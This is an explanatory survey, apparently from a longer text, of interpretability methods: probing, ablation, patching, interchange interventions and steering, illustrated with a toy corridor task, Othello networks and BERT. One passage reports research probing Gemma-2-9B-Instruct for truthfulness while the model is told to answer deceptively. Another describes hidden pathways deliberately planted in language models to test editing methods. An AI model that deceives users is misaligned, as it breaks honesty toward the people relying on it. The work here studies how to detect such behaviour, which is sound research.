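An artificial task showed more clearly that a probe can detect information irrelevant to a network's task. The network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, *a* or *b*, and the researchers inserted an irrelevant *c* at random into half the strings. A probe could still detect the *c* well above chance, though networks with fewer units encoded it less well. A network with spare capacity apparently retains some of its input just because training doesn't remove it. Testing whether the output depends on a decoded property requires an intervention.

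### A probe can fail on the wrong form

A probe can also miss a state that is there. Suppose two activations, a and b, are each +1 or −1, and the state is their product. The activations determine the state, but a linear probe can get at most three of the four combinations right, so its accuracy is at most 75% if the combinations are equally common. Something like this happens in Othello, where a disc's colour depends on both whose turn it is and whether the disc belongs to that player.

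A nonlinear probe would find the product, but it would also have more capacity to memorise or compute the answer itself. One compromise is to allow only certain kinds of nonlinearity. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) derives a family of polynomial probes, starting with linear ones. The second-degree probes include products of two activations, which are enough for this example.

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, instead build the structure of the world into the probe. Ordinary linear probes for Othello treat the 64 squares and three possible contents as 192 unrelated directions. The structured probe learns a vector r for each square and a vector f for each kind of content, and turns the activations into a matrix B. Its score for a given content on a given square is

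rᵀBf.

The probe uses the same three content vectors for every square and the same 64 square vectors for every content. With 52 numbers per square and two per content, it matched the linear probes' 99% accuracy with 57.5% as many parameters. Compressing the linear probes to the same size by a standard method gave only 85% accuracy, so the saving came from the structure and not just from compression.

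The probe's square vectors also reflected the layout of the board. About 60% of the vectors nearest to a square's vector belonged to its neighbours on the board. To check whether the probe would produce this layout by itself, Lee and colleagues trained it on random codes for real boards. It again reached 99% accuracy, so accuracy alone would not have distinguished the network from random codes. But row and column distances explained much less of the similarity between its square vectors (an R² of 0.24, against 0.54 for the real network).

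This method requires researchers to know what structure to look for. Lee and colleagues also don't claim that the network itself represents squares and contents separately.

### Ruling hypotheses out

Probes may still be useful for ruling things out. Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a negative result can be more informative than a positive one, and in principle they are right. The later part of a network receives only activations, so if those don't contain the position, the output can't depend on it.

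A failed probe is evidence only against the kinds of encoding it can detect, in the activations it was tested on. If a linear probe with ample data fails at some layer, we can conclude that this layer does not encode the position linearly. To conclude that the network does not track the position at all, we would also have to rule out other forms of encoding and, in a transformer, check the activations at earlier tokens, since later layers can draw on them.

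A probe's failure means little unless the probe could have detected the information had it been present. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) searched a language model's activations for the paths it had not chosen in small artificial worlds. The first probe scored 0.020, while a baseline using only the text and the choice scored 0.195, so the probe's failure revealed very little about the network. In a later experiment, Sion first confirmed that the method could detect signals known to be present, and then got 0.521 where chance was 0.5. This is stronger evidence of absence, though Sion doesn't treat it as proof.

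A low probe score can also come from the data. Garg trained transformers on a statistical task and then changed the test data. The best R² possible from the full input fell from 0.82 to 0.47, and the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The share of headroom the probe recovered rose from 78% to 82%, so the drop in its score doesn't show that the representation broke down.

Probes can rule out proxies more easily than they can rule out states. If a small probe scores well on data where a proxy doesn't predict the state, the network encodes more than that proxy.

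### Making the state and the proxies disagree

Building such data starts with a list of likely proxies. For the corridor these might be the sum over the last ten moves, the final move, the length of the walk and the total number of Rs.

We can deal with the first three by making pairs of walks. One walk begins "stay, R" and reaches 2, and the other begins "R, R" and reaches 3. We then add the same ten moves to both, chosen at random from those legal in both walks. The walks have the same length and last ten moves but end one position apart. If a network's activations depend only on the last ten moves, they are identical for both walks, so a probe must give the same answer twice and can be right at most once. Sion proves this 50% limit on accuracy for any pair of worlds that share the available cues but have different answers.

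The total number of Rs still predicts the position, because the higher walk always has one more. In other pairs the lower walk should have more Rs, as with "R, R, R, L, L", which ends at 2, and "stay, stay, stay, R, R", which ends at 3. We can check the pairs by fitting the probe to the listed proxies alone, without the network. If its accuracy is above 50%, the proxies still predict which walk ends higher.

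The probe should be trained as well as tested on these pairs, for the reason in the last column of the table above, and both walks of a pair should be on the same side of the train/test split. It also helps to use walks that are not too rare. R followed by ten stays separates position from window count cleanly, but from position 2 a random walk produces ten stays in a row with a probability of only 1 in 59,049, so a failure there might mean only that the network was never trained on anything like it.

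Selecting from existing records cannot rule out some proxies. For example, if no record shows the machine overheating without its warning light on, someone has to disconnect the light to produce one. The pairs also protect only against proxies on the list. A network could use a cue that nobody thought of, and the probe would score just as well.

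## What interventions on activations can and cannot show

Even if a probe can distinguish such pairs of walks, the network may not use the position. A probe only examines the activations that f₁, the first part of the network, produces. A causal intervention changes them before they reach f₂, the rest of the network. If the output then changes as it should for a different position, f₂ must use some of the information that the experimenter changed. It is harder to show that this information is the position and that the network ordinarily uses it in the same way.

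### Removing information

Ablation switches off part of a network, usually by setting some activations to zero or to their average over many inputs. Gatmiry and colleagues ablated the second attention layer of their sorting networks. The result depends on the replacement value. Suppose the corridor's position tracker stores the position in one activation. Zero isn't a position in the corridor, so f₂ could give any output for it. The average over long random walks is 3, and with that value the network allows all three moves everywhere. This is wrong only at the walls, where the walker spends 4/13 of its time, so the network would still predict correctly at 69% of steps without any information about the position.

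Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed one property at a time from BERT, a language network that predicts words from their context. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train a linear probe to read the property from the activations.
2. Delete the directions that the probe uses, so that it can no longer read anything.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common value.
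4. Run the rest of the network on the result.

Deleting many directions can harm a network whatever they encode, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted equally many random ones. Before any deletion, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly. (It could see the words it had to predict, which makes this an easy task.)

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word accuracy afterwards | Word accuracy after random deletion |
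|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could read phrase boundaries well, but deleting them did no harm. Deleting the coarse part of speech did far more damage than random deletion, which is good evidence that BERT uses it. The evidence for grammatical relations is weaker than Elazar and colleagues suggest. BERT has only 768 directions at this layer, and deleting 738 random ones did almost as much damage as deleting grammatical relations. When BERT had to predict hidden words, its training task, both deletions left accuracy at 4.7%. Deleting phrase boundaries also lowered accuracy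 by about a point here, so whether a property seems unused can depend on the task.

### Putting other information in

Patching replaces activations with those from another input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the example of a language model that completes sentences about landmarks. The experimenter runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves one component's activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" with the saved activations in place of that component's own. If the model now answers "Paris", the component probably helps recall where landmarks are.

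Replacing every activation in a layer would prove nothing, because f₂ would receive exactly what the first sentence gives it and would have to answer "Paris". An informative patch replaces only a part, which may be as small as one direction. If v is a direction of length 1, and the two inputs have activations h(source) and h(target), the patched activations are

h(target) + (p(source) − p(target)) × v,

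where p is the size of each input's activations along v. Everything perpendicular to v keeps its value from the target.

Steering adds a multiple of a chosen direction to the activations instead of copying a value from another run. The direction is often the difference between the average activations of two groups of inputs, such as walks that end at 5 and walks that end at 4. The experimenter can choose any multiple, so it is easy to choose one that is too large. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) mentions experiments that multiplied a feature by up to 15.

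### Testing a hypothesised variable

An interchange intervention is a patch whose effect the experimenter predicts precisely. To make the prediction, the experimenter writes down an algorithm that the network might implement, picks one of the algorithm's variables, and works out what should happen when that variable takes its value from another input.

For a recurrent network in the corridor, the algorithm could be "store the position and update it after each move". Suppose the target walk is "R, R, L", which reaches 3 after two moves and ends at 2. The source walk, "stay, R", also ends at 2, where all three next moves are legal. If we put the source's position into the target run after its second move, the L that follows should take the stored position from 2 to 1, and the network should rule out another L. L is legal at the end of both unedited walks, so the network can't pass by repeating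 an answer from the source. A failure would be harder to interpret, because a transformer that adds up all the moves afresh at every step could be unaffected by the edit and still track the position perfectly.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that a perfect score for all variables means that all possible interventions have the same effects in the algorithm and the network. Lower scores need to be compared with a baseline, because an edit with no effect can also produce matches. For example, if we swap the position at the end of long random walks, the source and target allow the same next moves 53% of the time, so an edit with no effect would score 53%. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) addresses this by focusing on pairs for which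 the swap should change the output.

A network may spread a variable over many activations. Distributed alignment search looks for such a variable by learning a new coordinate system for the activations. It copies the chosen coordinates from source to target, converts the result back to activations, and uses gradient descent to adjust the coordinate system until the outputs match the algorithm's predictions. The network's weights stay fixed. The search can fit chance patterns in its training pairs, so it should be scored on new pairs.

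Even a perfect score may not fully show what a representation encodes. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) reports a perfect match between a network's activations and a variable for whether one word entails another, but further analysis showed that the representation could be split into parts that merely identified the words. The restriction to linear coordinates also matters, because Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that, under reasonable assumptions, a sufficiently flexible map can match any network to any algorithm. As with probes, a match therefore means little unless the map's flexibility is limited.

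### Pairs that separate the state from a proxy

To find out whether an internal variable is the position or the window count, we need some pairs of walks that agree on one and differ on the other. Take these two sequences of ten moves:

- M: L, R, stay, R, L, stay, R, stay, R, stay
- N: R, R, L, R, stay, R, R, stay, L, R

With two moves in front, they give three walks:

| Walk | Position | Window count | Legal next moves |
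|---|---|---|---|
| A: stay, R, then M | 4 | 3 | L, stay, R |
| B: R, R, then M | 5 | 3 | L, stay |
| C: stay, stay, then N | 5 | 5 | L, stay |

After the last move, we take the activation that supposedly represents the position in one walk, copy it into another walk, and measure the probability of R.

| Patch | What changes | Position tracker | Window counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| B into A | Position only | Rules out R | No change |
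| C into B | Window count only | No change | Rules out R |
| C into A | Both | Rules out R | Rules out R |

Only the first two patches can distinguish the networks. A network that uses both quantities would respond to both of these patches, and the sizes of the responses would show roughly how much it relies on each quantity.

The patch from C into B also corrects a mistake. The window counter wrongly allows R on walk B because its count is only 3. The patch raises the count to 5. An experimenter who looked only for better predictions would take this as evidence that the network represents position.

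A network that used the total number of Rs could also respond to the first patch. As with probes, the test should therefore include pairs where the walk that ends higher has fewer Rs.

### Where decoding and causal effect come apart

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared probes and patches in a vision transformer that counted black shapes on a grid. The twelve-layer network treats each square of the image as a token and reads its answer from an extra token called CLS. It counted one to ten shapes with 100% accuracy.

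In one experiment, the researchers took an image of two objects and made a copy with one removed. They then copied the remaining object's activations from the two-object run into the one-object run. Patching the middle layers this way changed the network's answer from 1 to 2, although probes could read the total count only weakly from object tokens at those layers. In the final layers, probes read the count from object tokens with over 90% accuracy, but patching those tokens no longer had any effect. Probes could also read the count from the CLS token with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but patching that token changed the answer only in the final layers.

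Huang and Chang found the same general pattern in 20 pairs of images. The middle-layer result is less puzzling given that the probe had to distinguish many counts, while the patch only had to turn a 1 into a 2. Patches from images with more objects did not reliably transfer the full count. For example, when the source image had four objects and the target had one, patching the shared object gave an answer of 2. The middle-layer result for CLS doesn't show that the information in CLS is useless, because later layers may overwrite the patched count by adding information from the object tokens, as Huang and Chang suggest.

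In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that predicts from the activations of the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct whether a statement is true. The model was told to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. They split the probe's direction into smaller parts with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a fixed set of 16,384.

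They ranked the features in two ways, by how closely each aligned with the probe and by how sensitive the model's answer was to it. The top 200 on each list had 22 features in common, against about 2 by chance. The researchers then removed 16 features at a time:

| Features removed | Answers that flipped | Change in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's readings | 17.6% | 39.9% |
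| High on both lists | 12.1% | 4.9% |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 16.4% |
| Highest sensitivity | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

The features most aligned with the probe changed the probe's output more than three times as much as the features high on both lists, but flipped only half as many of the model's answers. A feature's alignment with a probe is therefore a poor guide to its effect on the model.

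The paper's title is stronger than its results, however. Removing the whole probe direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so that direction does affect the model. The researchers also used the probe to choose the set in the first row, but they took account of how active each feature was as well. The flips are also weak evidence about deception, because the edit mostly pushed the model towards one answer. When the researchers removed the features high on both lists, 86 of 90 flips went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%.

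### Activations the network never produces

Editing activations can put a network into a state that no input would produce. Suppose a layer's ordinary activations fill a disc of radius 1 around zero. Taking the first coordinate from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that this happens for nearly every shape once an experimenter has tried enough combinations, and they found that three common methods produce activations outside the ordinary range.

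Many departures are harmless because the direction has no effect on later layers. Others produce the expected answer by an abnormal route. In one example by Grant and colleagues, a small circuit answers "A" if any of three units is active. Class A inputs activate only the first or second unit, and class B inputs activate none. Adding the average difference between the classes to the activations makes the circuit answer "A" for every B input, but for one kind of B input it does so only by activating the third unit, which no unedited input activates. The edit's success on those inputs therefore shows nothing about how the circuit normally recognises class A.

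An abnormal activation can also have an effect only in some contexts. In an extended version of the circuit, the same edit gives class A until a separate context signal passes 0.75, and then gives a third class, which a signal of that size would not normally produce. A researcher who tries an edit in only a few contexts could easily miss this.

### The dispute over subspace edits

Makelov and colleagues argue that searches for a single direction are especially likely to find a route the network doesn't normally use. Their toy network turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, so the output equals x. The first hidden value varies with the input but has no effect on the output, while the second is always 0 but would affect the output if it changed.

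Patching from the input 5 into the input 1 along the direction halfway between the first two units changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching the third unit, which ordinarily carries the signal, gives the same output. The patch along the halfway direction uses the difference between the inputs in the first unit, which has no effect on the output, to change the second unit, which does affect the output but ordinarily never varies.

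They found something similar in GPT-2, a small language model, on sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", and one of the model's internal signals depends on which name came first. Patching a single direction in one layer's hidden units reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, but replacing all of those units' activations did not reduce it. Removing the part of the direction that does not affect the output of later weights shrank the reduction to 13.5%. In the residual stream, the running total that passes between layers, a direction found in the same way reversed the preference on average, and still did after the equivalent removal.

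Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this removal test also rejects good directions. In the toy network, it rejects even the third unit, because removing the part of that direction that the output weights ignore leaves only 20% of its effect, so the patch from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5. They also point out that the disputed direction in GPT-2 changed the predicted name only about 4% of the time, compared with 70% for the direction in the residual stream, and they regard 4% as a failure to find anything.

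Wu and colleagues have a good case on the toy network. Patching the third unit gives (1, 0, 5), which the network never produces either, and Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the coordinates can exchange the roles of the two directions. GPT-2 is different because its components are separate. If replacing all of a layer's hidden units has no useful effect, a successful edit of one direction in them is poor evidence that the layer ordinarily carries the signal. The low rate of changed answers doesn't resolve this problem, because several components often contribute to an answer and each may shift it only partway.

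In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) later tested what happens when an abnormal route definitely exists by adding hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could influence the answer after an edit. The researchers then ran distributed alignment search on the altered models. On a task about "he" and "she", when the pathways drove units outside their ordinary range, 81–100% of the successful edits worked mainly through the pathways. On a task about singular and plural verbs, the share ranged from almost zero in GPT-2 to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B.

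Checking whether edited activations looked normal did not reliably identify edits that worked through a hidden pathway. On the "he" and "she" task, those edits tended to produce activations closer to ordinary ones than edits that worked properly did. A better test held later units within their ordinary range and measured how much of the effect disappeared. It detected pathways that pushed individual units out of range, but was unreliable when each unit stayed in range and only the combination of values was unusual.

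In the unaltered models, this test flagged at most 0.8% of successful edits by standard methods. It flagged about 30% on the verb task in Qwen2.5-7B when the search had to avoid the direction it would normally find. But in the altered models, the test had flagged at most 2.6% of the pathways that worked through unusual combinations, so the low rates don't show that real networks lack such pathways. The experiment shows that a search will often exploit an abnormal route if one is available, but it doesn't show how often one is available.

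### Side effects and backups

An edit may change more than its target. Deleting the position from a network's activations could also delete some information about the total number of Rs, since the two are correlated. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by giving BERT the deleted property back as an explicit input and retraining the later layers. Word accuracy recovered fully when the property was the coarse part of speech, but it reached only 73.8% for grammatical relations, so deleting those had also removed other useful information.

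Simulated worlds allow a stricter check, because researchers can use the simulator to find out what an intervention should change and what it should leave the same. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026), by a different Liu and Chen, studies a recurrent network that predicts the motion of two colliding objects. Its training data included pairs of runs that were identical until one object's velocity was changed in one direction in one of the runs. The researchers learned a small edit to the network's activations that was meant to have the same effect as this change. They applied it once and let the network predict twelve further steps without new observations.

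The edit used only four of 192 directions, and the network continued along the intended path. Random edits and edits towards the wrong target served as controls. Edits to position failed the equivalent checks, so success with one variable did not carry over to another. The four directions aren't the network's whole state, because the effect of the edit quickly spread to the rest of its activations.

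Sometimes a network compensates for an edit. Makelov and colleagues cite a finding by McGrath and colleagues (2023) that normally inactive components can take over when an experimenter ablates another component. Suppose a corridor network stores the position twice and uses the second copy only if the first is missing. Ablating either copy alone leaves every prediction correct, even though the network depends on the position. Only ablating both would reveal that dependence. An edit that has no effect is therefore weak evidence that a network doesn't use a variable, unless the experimenter has looked for other copies.

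### Why a successful edit does not show correct tracking

An edit tests how f₂ uses a variable, but it bypasses the part of f₁ that computes that variable. Suppose an experimenter writes 5 into the window counter's count after a walk of 500 moves. The network rules out R, as the position tracker would, and writing any other value from 1 to 5 also gives the right moves for the corresponding position. Every edit would succeed, even though the count that the network computes is wrong on most long walks.

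Copying the value from a real run is a better test, because the copy includes any mistake f₁ made. But on walks of ten moves or fewer, where the position and the window count are equal, every patch that changes one changes the other by the same amount. The window counter would therefore get a perfect interchange score, however many pairs of short walks were tested. Wu and colleagues say that even a score of 100% supports the hypothesised algorithm only for the interventions the experimenter performed.

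Longer walks make pairs like A, B and C possible, but they still expose only windows shorter than the walk. Experiments on an Othello network have a similar limit. When researchers flip a disc's colour in the network's activations, its predicted moves change as the rules require. This shows that the network uses its record of the disc's colour, but not that the record is correct in games unlike those tested.

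## Othello: a board state computed by many local rules

Researchers have probed and edited the Othello network's internal record of the board, and have analyzed some of the computations that produce it. These computations use many rules that are sometimes wrong, yet the record is nearly always right. This makes Othello a good test of whether "world representation" and "heuristic" are competing descriptions of a network.

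### The game and the network

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 8 × 8 squares. Four discs fill the centre at the start, and black moves first. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. All trapped discs then change colour. A player with no legal move misses a turn. The state is the content of all 64 squares plus whose turn it is. It is much harder to track than a position in a corridor, because which discs a move flips depends on the colours of the discs already on the board, and those depend on earlier flips.

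Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent world representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each of the 60 playable squares was one token, and the network received only the sequence of tokens. The input didn't indicate that C4 is next to B4, or even that there was a board. The trained network's most probable next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. This test is harder to pass than the one in the corridor, because Othello has no move that is always legal, as "stay" is in the corridor.

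To test for memorisation, they trained another network on games that did not open with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02%, so memorising whole games can't explain its accuracy, though its training games may have included some of the same boards, reached through a different order of moves.

### Reading and editing the board

Li and colleagues trained linear probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. These were wrong at least 20.4% of the time, not much better than the 26.7% error on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7%, but never got below 25.4% on an untrained network, so their extra capacity was not enough to compute the board from the moves.

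The researchers then edited the board by using gradient descent to adjust the activations, but not the weights, until the probe classified one disc as a different colour. They repeated this at several successive layers, because later layers would otherwise use unedited information. They compared the network's N most probable moves with the N legal moves on the edited board, counting each illegal move included and each legal move omitted as an error. The average was 0.12 errors, against 2.68 without the edit. Each illegal move in the list displaces a legal one and so adds two errors, which means that at most 6% of the edited cases contained any mistake.

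The edits worked equally well on boards that no legal game can reach, with 0.06 errors against 2.59, so the network can't have memorized the legal moves for those boards. But it could still get them right without a single general rule if it checks one line of squares at a time, because each line can be familiar even when the whole board is impossible.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the linear probes had failed because of their labels. They instead labelled each disc "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move. Linear probes then reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 61.8% for guessing the most common content of each square at each stage of the game. Some attention heads attended only to every second move, and therefore to one player's moves. To change a disc from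 "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" direction for that square to the activations at every layer, which left 0.10 errors per case.

The network therefore has a world representation in the sense used here, at least on random games. The network trained on championship games is less reliable and may treat the same board differently depending on the opening that led to it. Even when the board can be read from a network, the network may not use it when learning a new task.

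### A rule that misfires

None of this explains how the network works out the board. Lin and colleagues investigated that in 2024, in work that Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, later extended. One case study, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, traces a single neuron in the second layer. Letters stand for rows and numbers for columns, so B4, C4 and D4 run down the board from A4 at the edge. The neuron follows this rule:

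if A4 was just played, and B4 and C4 are not empty, push B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours".

The player who has just taken A4 is now the opponent of the player about to move, so any discs that the move flipped should read "yours". The check on B4 works as follows:

1. A neuron in the first layer responds when A4 is played and sends a positive signal to the second-layer neuron.
2. Three attention heads in the first layer carry information about whether B4 appeared earlier in the game.
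3. If it did not, another first-layer neuron fires and cancels the positive signal.

The rule is only roughly right. In Othello, playing A4 flips discs down the column only if an unbroken line of opposing discs lies between A4 and one of the player's own discs. The neuron responds to whether two squares are occupied, regardless of whose discs are on them.

In 13 of the 50 games examined, at least one of B4 and C4 was not "yours" after A4 was played. In six of these, one of the squares was empty, and the neuron correctly did not fire. In the other seven, at least one of the discs was "mine", but the neuron fired anyway and pushed the reading in the wrong direction. The final reading was still correct in all seven games, though the network usually took more layers to reach it. In one game, a probe read C4 as "yours" after the second layer, gave no clear reading after the third, and read "mine"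 after the fourth.

The neuron is also only one of many contributors. In the example that first drew attention to it, the rule explained 20–25% of the network's shift towards representing C4 as "yours". Two other neurons in the same layer, which also respond to A4 and affect how the network represents several squares below it, supplied 30% of that layer's direct contribution.

The rule is a heuristic, but it helps compute the board state. If the network adds up enough such rules, with later ones correcting earlier ones, the result can be a reliable representation of the board.

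### Neurons for legal moves

The network also has to compute the legal moves from the board. Lin and colleagues counted 1,036 patterns of discs that make a move legal. These patterns differ in starting square, direction and length.

They treated each neuron as a detector that is "on" above some activation threshold, and rated each detector by its F1 score. This score is close to 1 only if the neuron is on for nearly all boards that contain its patterns and off for nearly all others. Across 60,000 boards, 610 neurons had an F1 above 0.99 for a group of patterns that all make the same move legal. Such neurons in the fifth to seventh layers covered 75.2% of all patterns. With an F1 threshold of 0.9 and no other restriction on which neurons counted, coverage rose to 90.6%.

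The true coverage may be higher still. We get exactly 1,036 patterns by counting over all 64 squares, but 76 of them lead to a move on one of the four centre squares, which are never empty. If the percentages are out of 1,036, the neurons cover about 81% and 98% of the 960 patterns that can occur.

Lin and colleagues also tested pattern neurons by switching them off. In the fourth to seventh layers, this lowered the probability of the neuron's square by 1.5 percentage points on average and raised that of other squares by 0.03 points. In the final layer, it raised the probability of the neuron's square by 15 points, so those neurons normally lower the probability of legal moves. The researchers suggest that the reduction helps the network spread its probability evenly over the legal moves, as random training games require.

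Singh and colleagues automated the search by fitting a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move, to every neuron. In the sixth layer, trees of at most four questions explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Replacing rule-like neurons with the outputs of their trees kept the network's accuracy high, while replacing them with their average activations made it fall sharply.

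They also tested whether the neurons were specific to their patterns by choosing, for each square, two patterns that make it legal and switching off the neurons for one of them. For the 48 squares outside the central 4 × 4 block, the probability of the move fell below a tenth of its original value in 34.4% of cases where the move depended on the targeted pattern, compared with 7.9% where it depended on the other pattern. The neurons clearly do what their trees describe, but in most cases at least a tenth of the probability remained, so the network has other ways to reach the same answer.

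### Shortcuts around the board

Some of those other ways don't need the whole board. Lin and colleagues found neurons that respond mainly to the move number, which helps predict which moves are legal because edge and corner squares are more often legal late in the game.

Nanda and colleagues noticed something similar when they checked at which layer the model first computed the board and the legal moves correctly. From about move 30, the legal moves were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board, and this happened more often as the game went on. It still happened when they checked only the squares needed to make each move legal. As the board fills up, a larger share of the empty squares becomes legal, so a simpler rule may be enough to predict the legal moves.

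Even so, the network uses its board representation late in the game. Editing that representation after move 30 changed the predictions as the rules require, with 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without the edit. The board seems to be one of several ways the network arrives at its predictions. This makes it a causal world model but probably not a causally complete one, in the terms Li later introduced with Viégas and Wattenberg.

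### Could a transformer do it more neatly?

Lin and colleagues' best guess was that the network is a bag of independent heuristics, but they could not rule out that it also learns a single succinct algorithm. They also worried that the network was too large for its task, and so had room to memorise many rules that a smaller network would have to replace with something more general.

It is also unclear what a neater solution would look like. A person following a game keeps a board and updates it after every move. A transformer can't do this for long, because each layer can use only the results of lower layers, at the current token and earlier ones. If the fifth layer completes the board for move 20, the board for move 21 can be computed in the sixth layer at the earliest, and the board for move 22 in the seventh. As Nanda and colleagues point out, updating the board this way would take 60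 layers for the longest games, which have 60 moves, and the network has only eight layers.

This rules out a component that computes exactly which discs each move flips. Such a component would need the owner of each disc as an input, which depends on its own outputs for earlier moves. The network has to use partly computed information instead, and rules like the one for A4, which are usually right and can be corrected later, may be close to the best it can do.

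The argument rules out only one natural algorithm. A network could instead combine moves in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on, covering 60 moves in six rounds. But each combination would have to describe its effect on every board it might be applied to, and there is no obvious compact way to do that.

The number of rules is also weaker evidence against a general algorithm than it seems. "An empty square, then opposing discs, then one of your own" is a single short rule, but a network that checks all squares at once needs a copy for each place where the pattern can occur. A complete set of pattern neurons would implement that rule exactly, with no errors when the board state is correct. The label "bag of heuristics" therefore fits the first half of the computation, where rules infer the board state and are sometimes wrong, better than the second half, where rules identify the legal moves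 from it.

There is some evidence for more general machinery in the first half too. Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe can read which discs the latest move flipped, with an F1 of up to 97%. Subtracting the "flipped" direction for one disc made the predicted moves fit a board on which that disc had not flipped, with 0.486 errors compared with 1.686 without the edit. Singh and colleagues also cite Maar (2025), who identified global "flip" circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to later ones and do not consist of local rules. This is mild evidence against the board state being computed only by independent local rules, though such rules could easily coexist with more general mechanisms.

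### More networks and other rules

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including GPT-2, Llama-2 and Mistral, on Othello. When the models were trained on all the synthetic games, each one's most probable move was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. When they had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. Prior training on ordinary text often made the models worse at the game.

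Yuan and Søgaard regard their results as stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes, mainly because the activations of different models became similar after a linear mapping. The similarity ranged from 73% to 97% on synthetic games, but the models in this comparison were trained on only 20,000 games and still predicted illegal moves 24–38% of the time. Two networks can also resemble each other because they rely on the same proxies, so each still needs to be compared with the true board.

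*MetaOthello* offers a stricter test by changing the rules. Chawla, Hall and Lovato trained each network on a mixture of two games. In one pair, the second game was ordinary Othello with the move tokens scrambled. The probe directions for the two versions initially seemed unrelated, with a cosine similarity of 0.03, where 1 means identical directions. After a rotation at each layer, the similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions. The network had apparently learned the same board separately for each set of move tokens.

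Another variant flips only the outermost trapped discs, so some sequences of moves are legal in both games but lead to different boards. The network represented both boards using largely the same directions, and editing its board for one game worked almost as well with probes trained on the other game. A small circuit in the middle layers added a signal on the squares where the boards disagreed. Among moves legal in only one of the two games, the researchers measured the share of probability on those legal in ordinary Othello. Steering the circuit one way raised that share from 0.48 to 0.68, and steering it the other way lowered it to 0.01.

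The result was different when the second game deleted trapped discs and had looser rules about where to play. Of 20 million random games under those rules, only about 19 would still be legal in ordinary Othello at move 10, so tracking both boards would rarely have helped the network during training. On sequences legal in both games, a probe read the ordinary board with about 99% accuracy but the variant's board with only 67%, although it read the variant's board well in typical games of the variant.

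### When the rules are broken

The activations encode more than the board. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, replaced single moves in real games with illegal ones and trained a linear probe to detect them. The probe was 89% accurate, with an AUC of 0.94. A second probe classified moves as legal or as one of three kinds of violation: playing on an occupied square, trapping no discs, and making a move only the opponent could make. It was 78% accurate, compared with 25% for guessing.

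Cao and colleagues also built a detector that needs no labelled examples. It measures how far the activations move from one turn to the next and compares that distance with the distance in legal games. Its AUC was 0.68, or 0.75 when they first passed the activations through a sparse autoencoder. They do not claim that the network uses any of these signals.

Their experiments also show how small errors add up. When the network generated 1,000 games by sampling each move from its predicted probabilities, 885 were legal throughout. That works out to an illegal move rate of about 0.2%, roughly twenty times the error rate for the network's single most probable move. Illegal moves also became more likely towards the end of the game, where Nanda and colleagues had found that the board probes were less accurate.

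### Arithmetic without a board

Language models also appear to do arithmetic with local rules. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models on problems such as "226 − 68 =", in which each number is a single token. Using patching, they identified a circuit that accounted for 96% of the models' performance on problems they answered correctly. In the circuit's middle and late layers, about 200 neurons per layer were enough.

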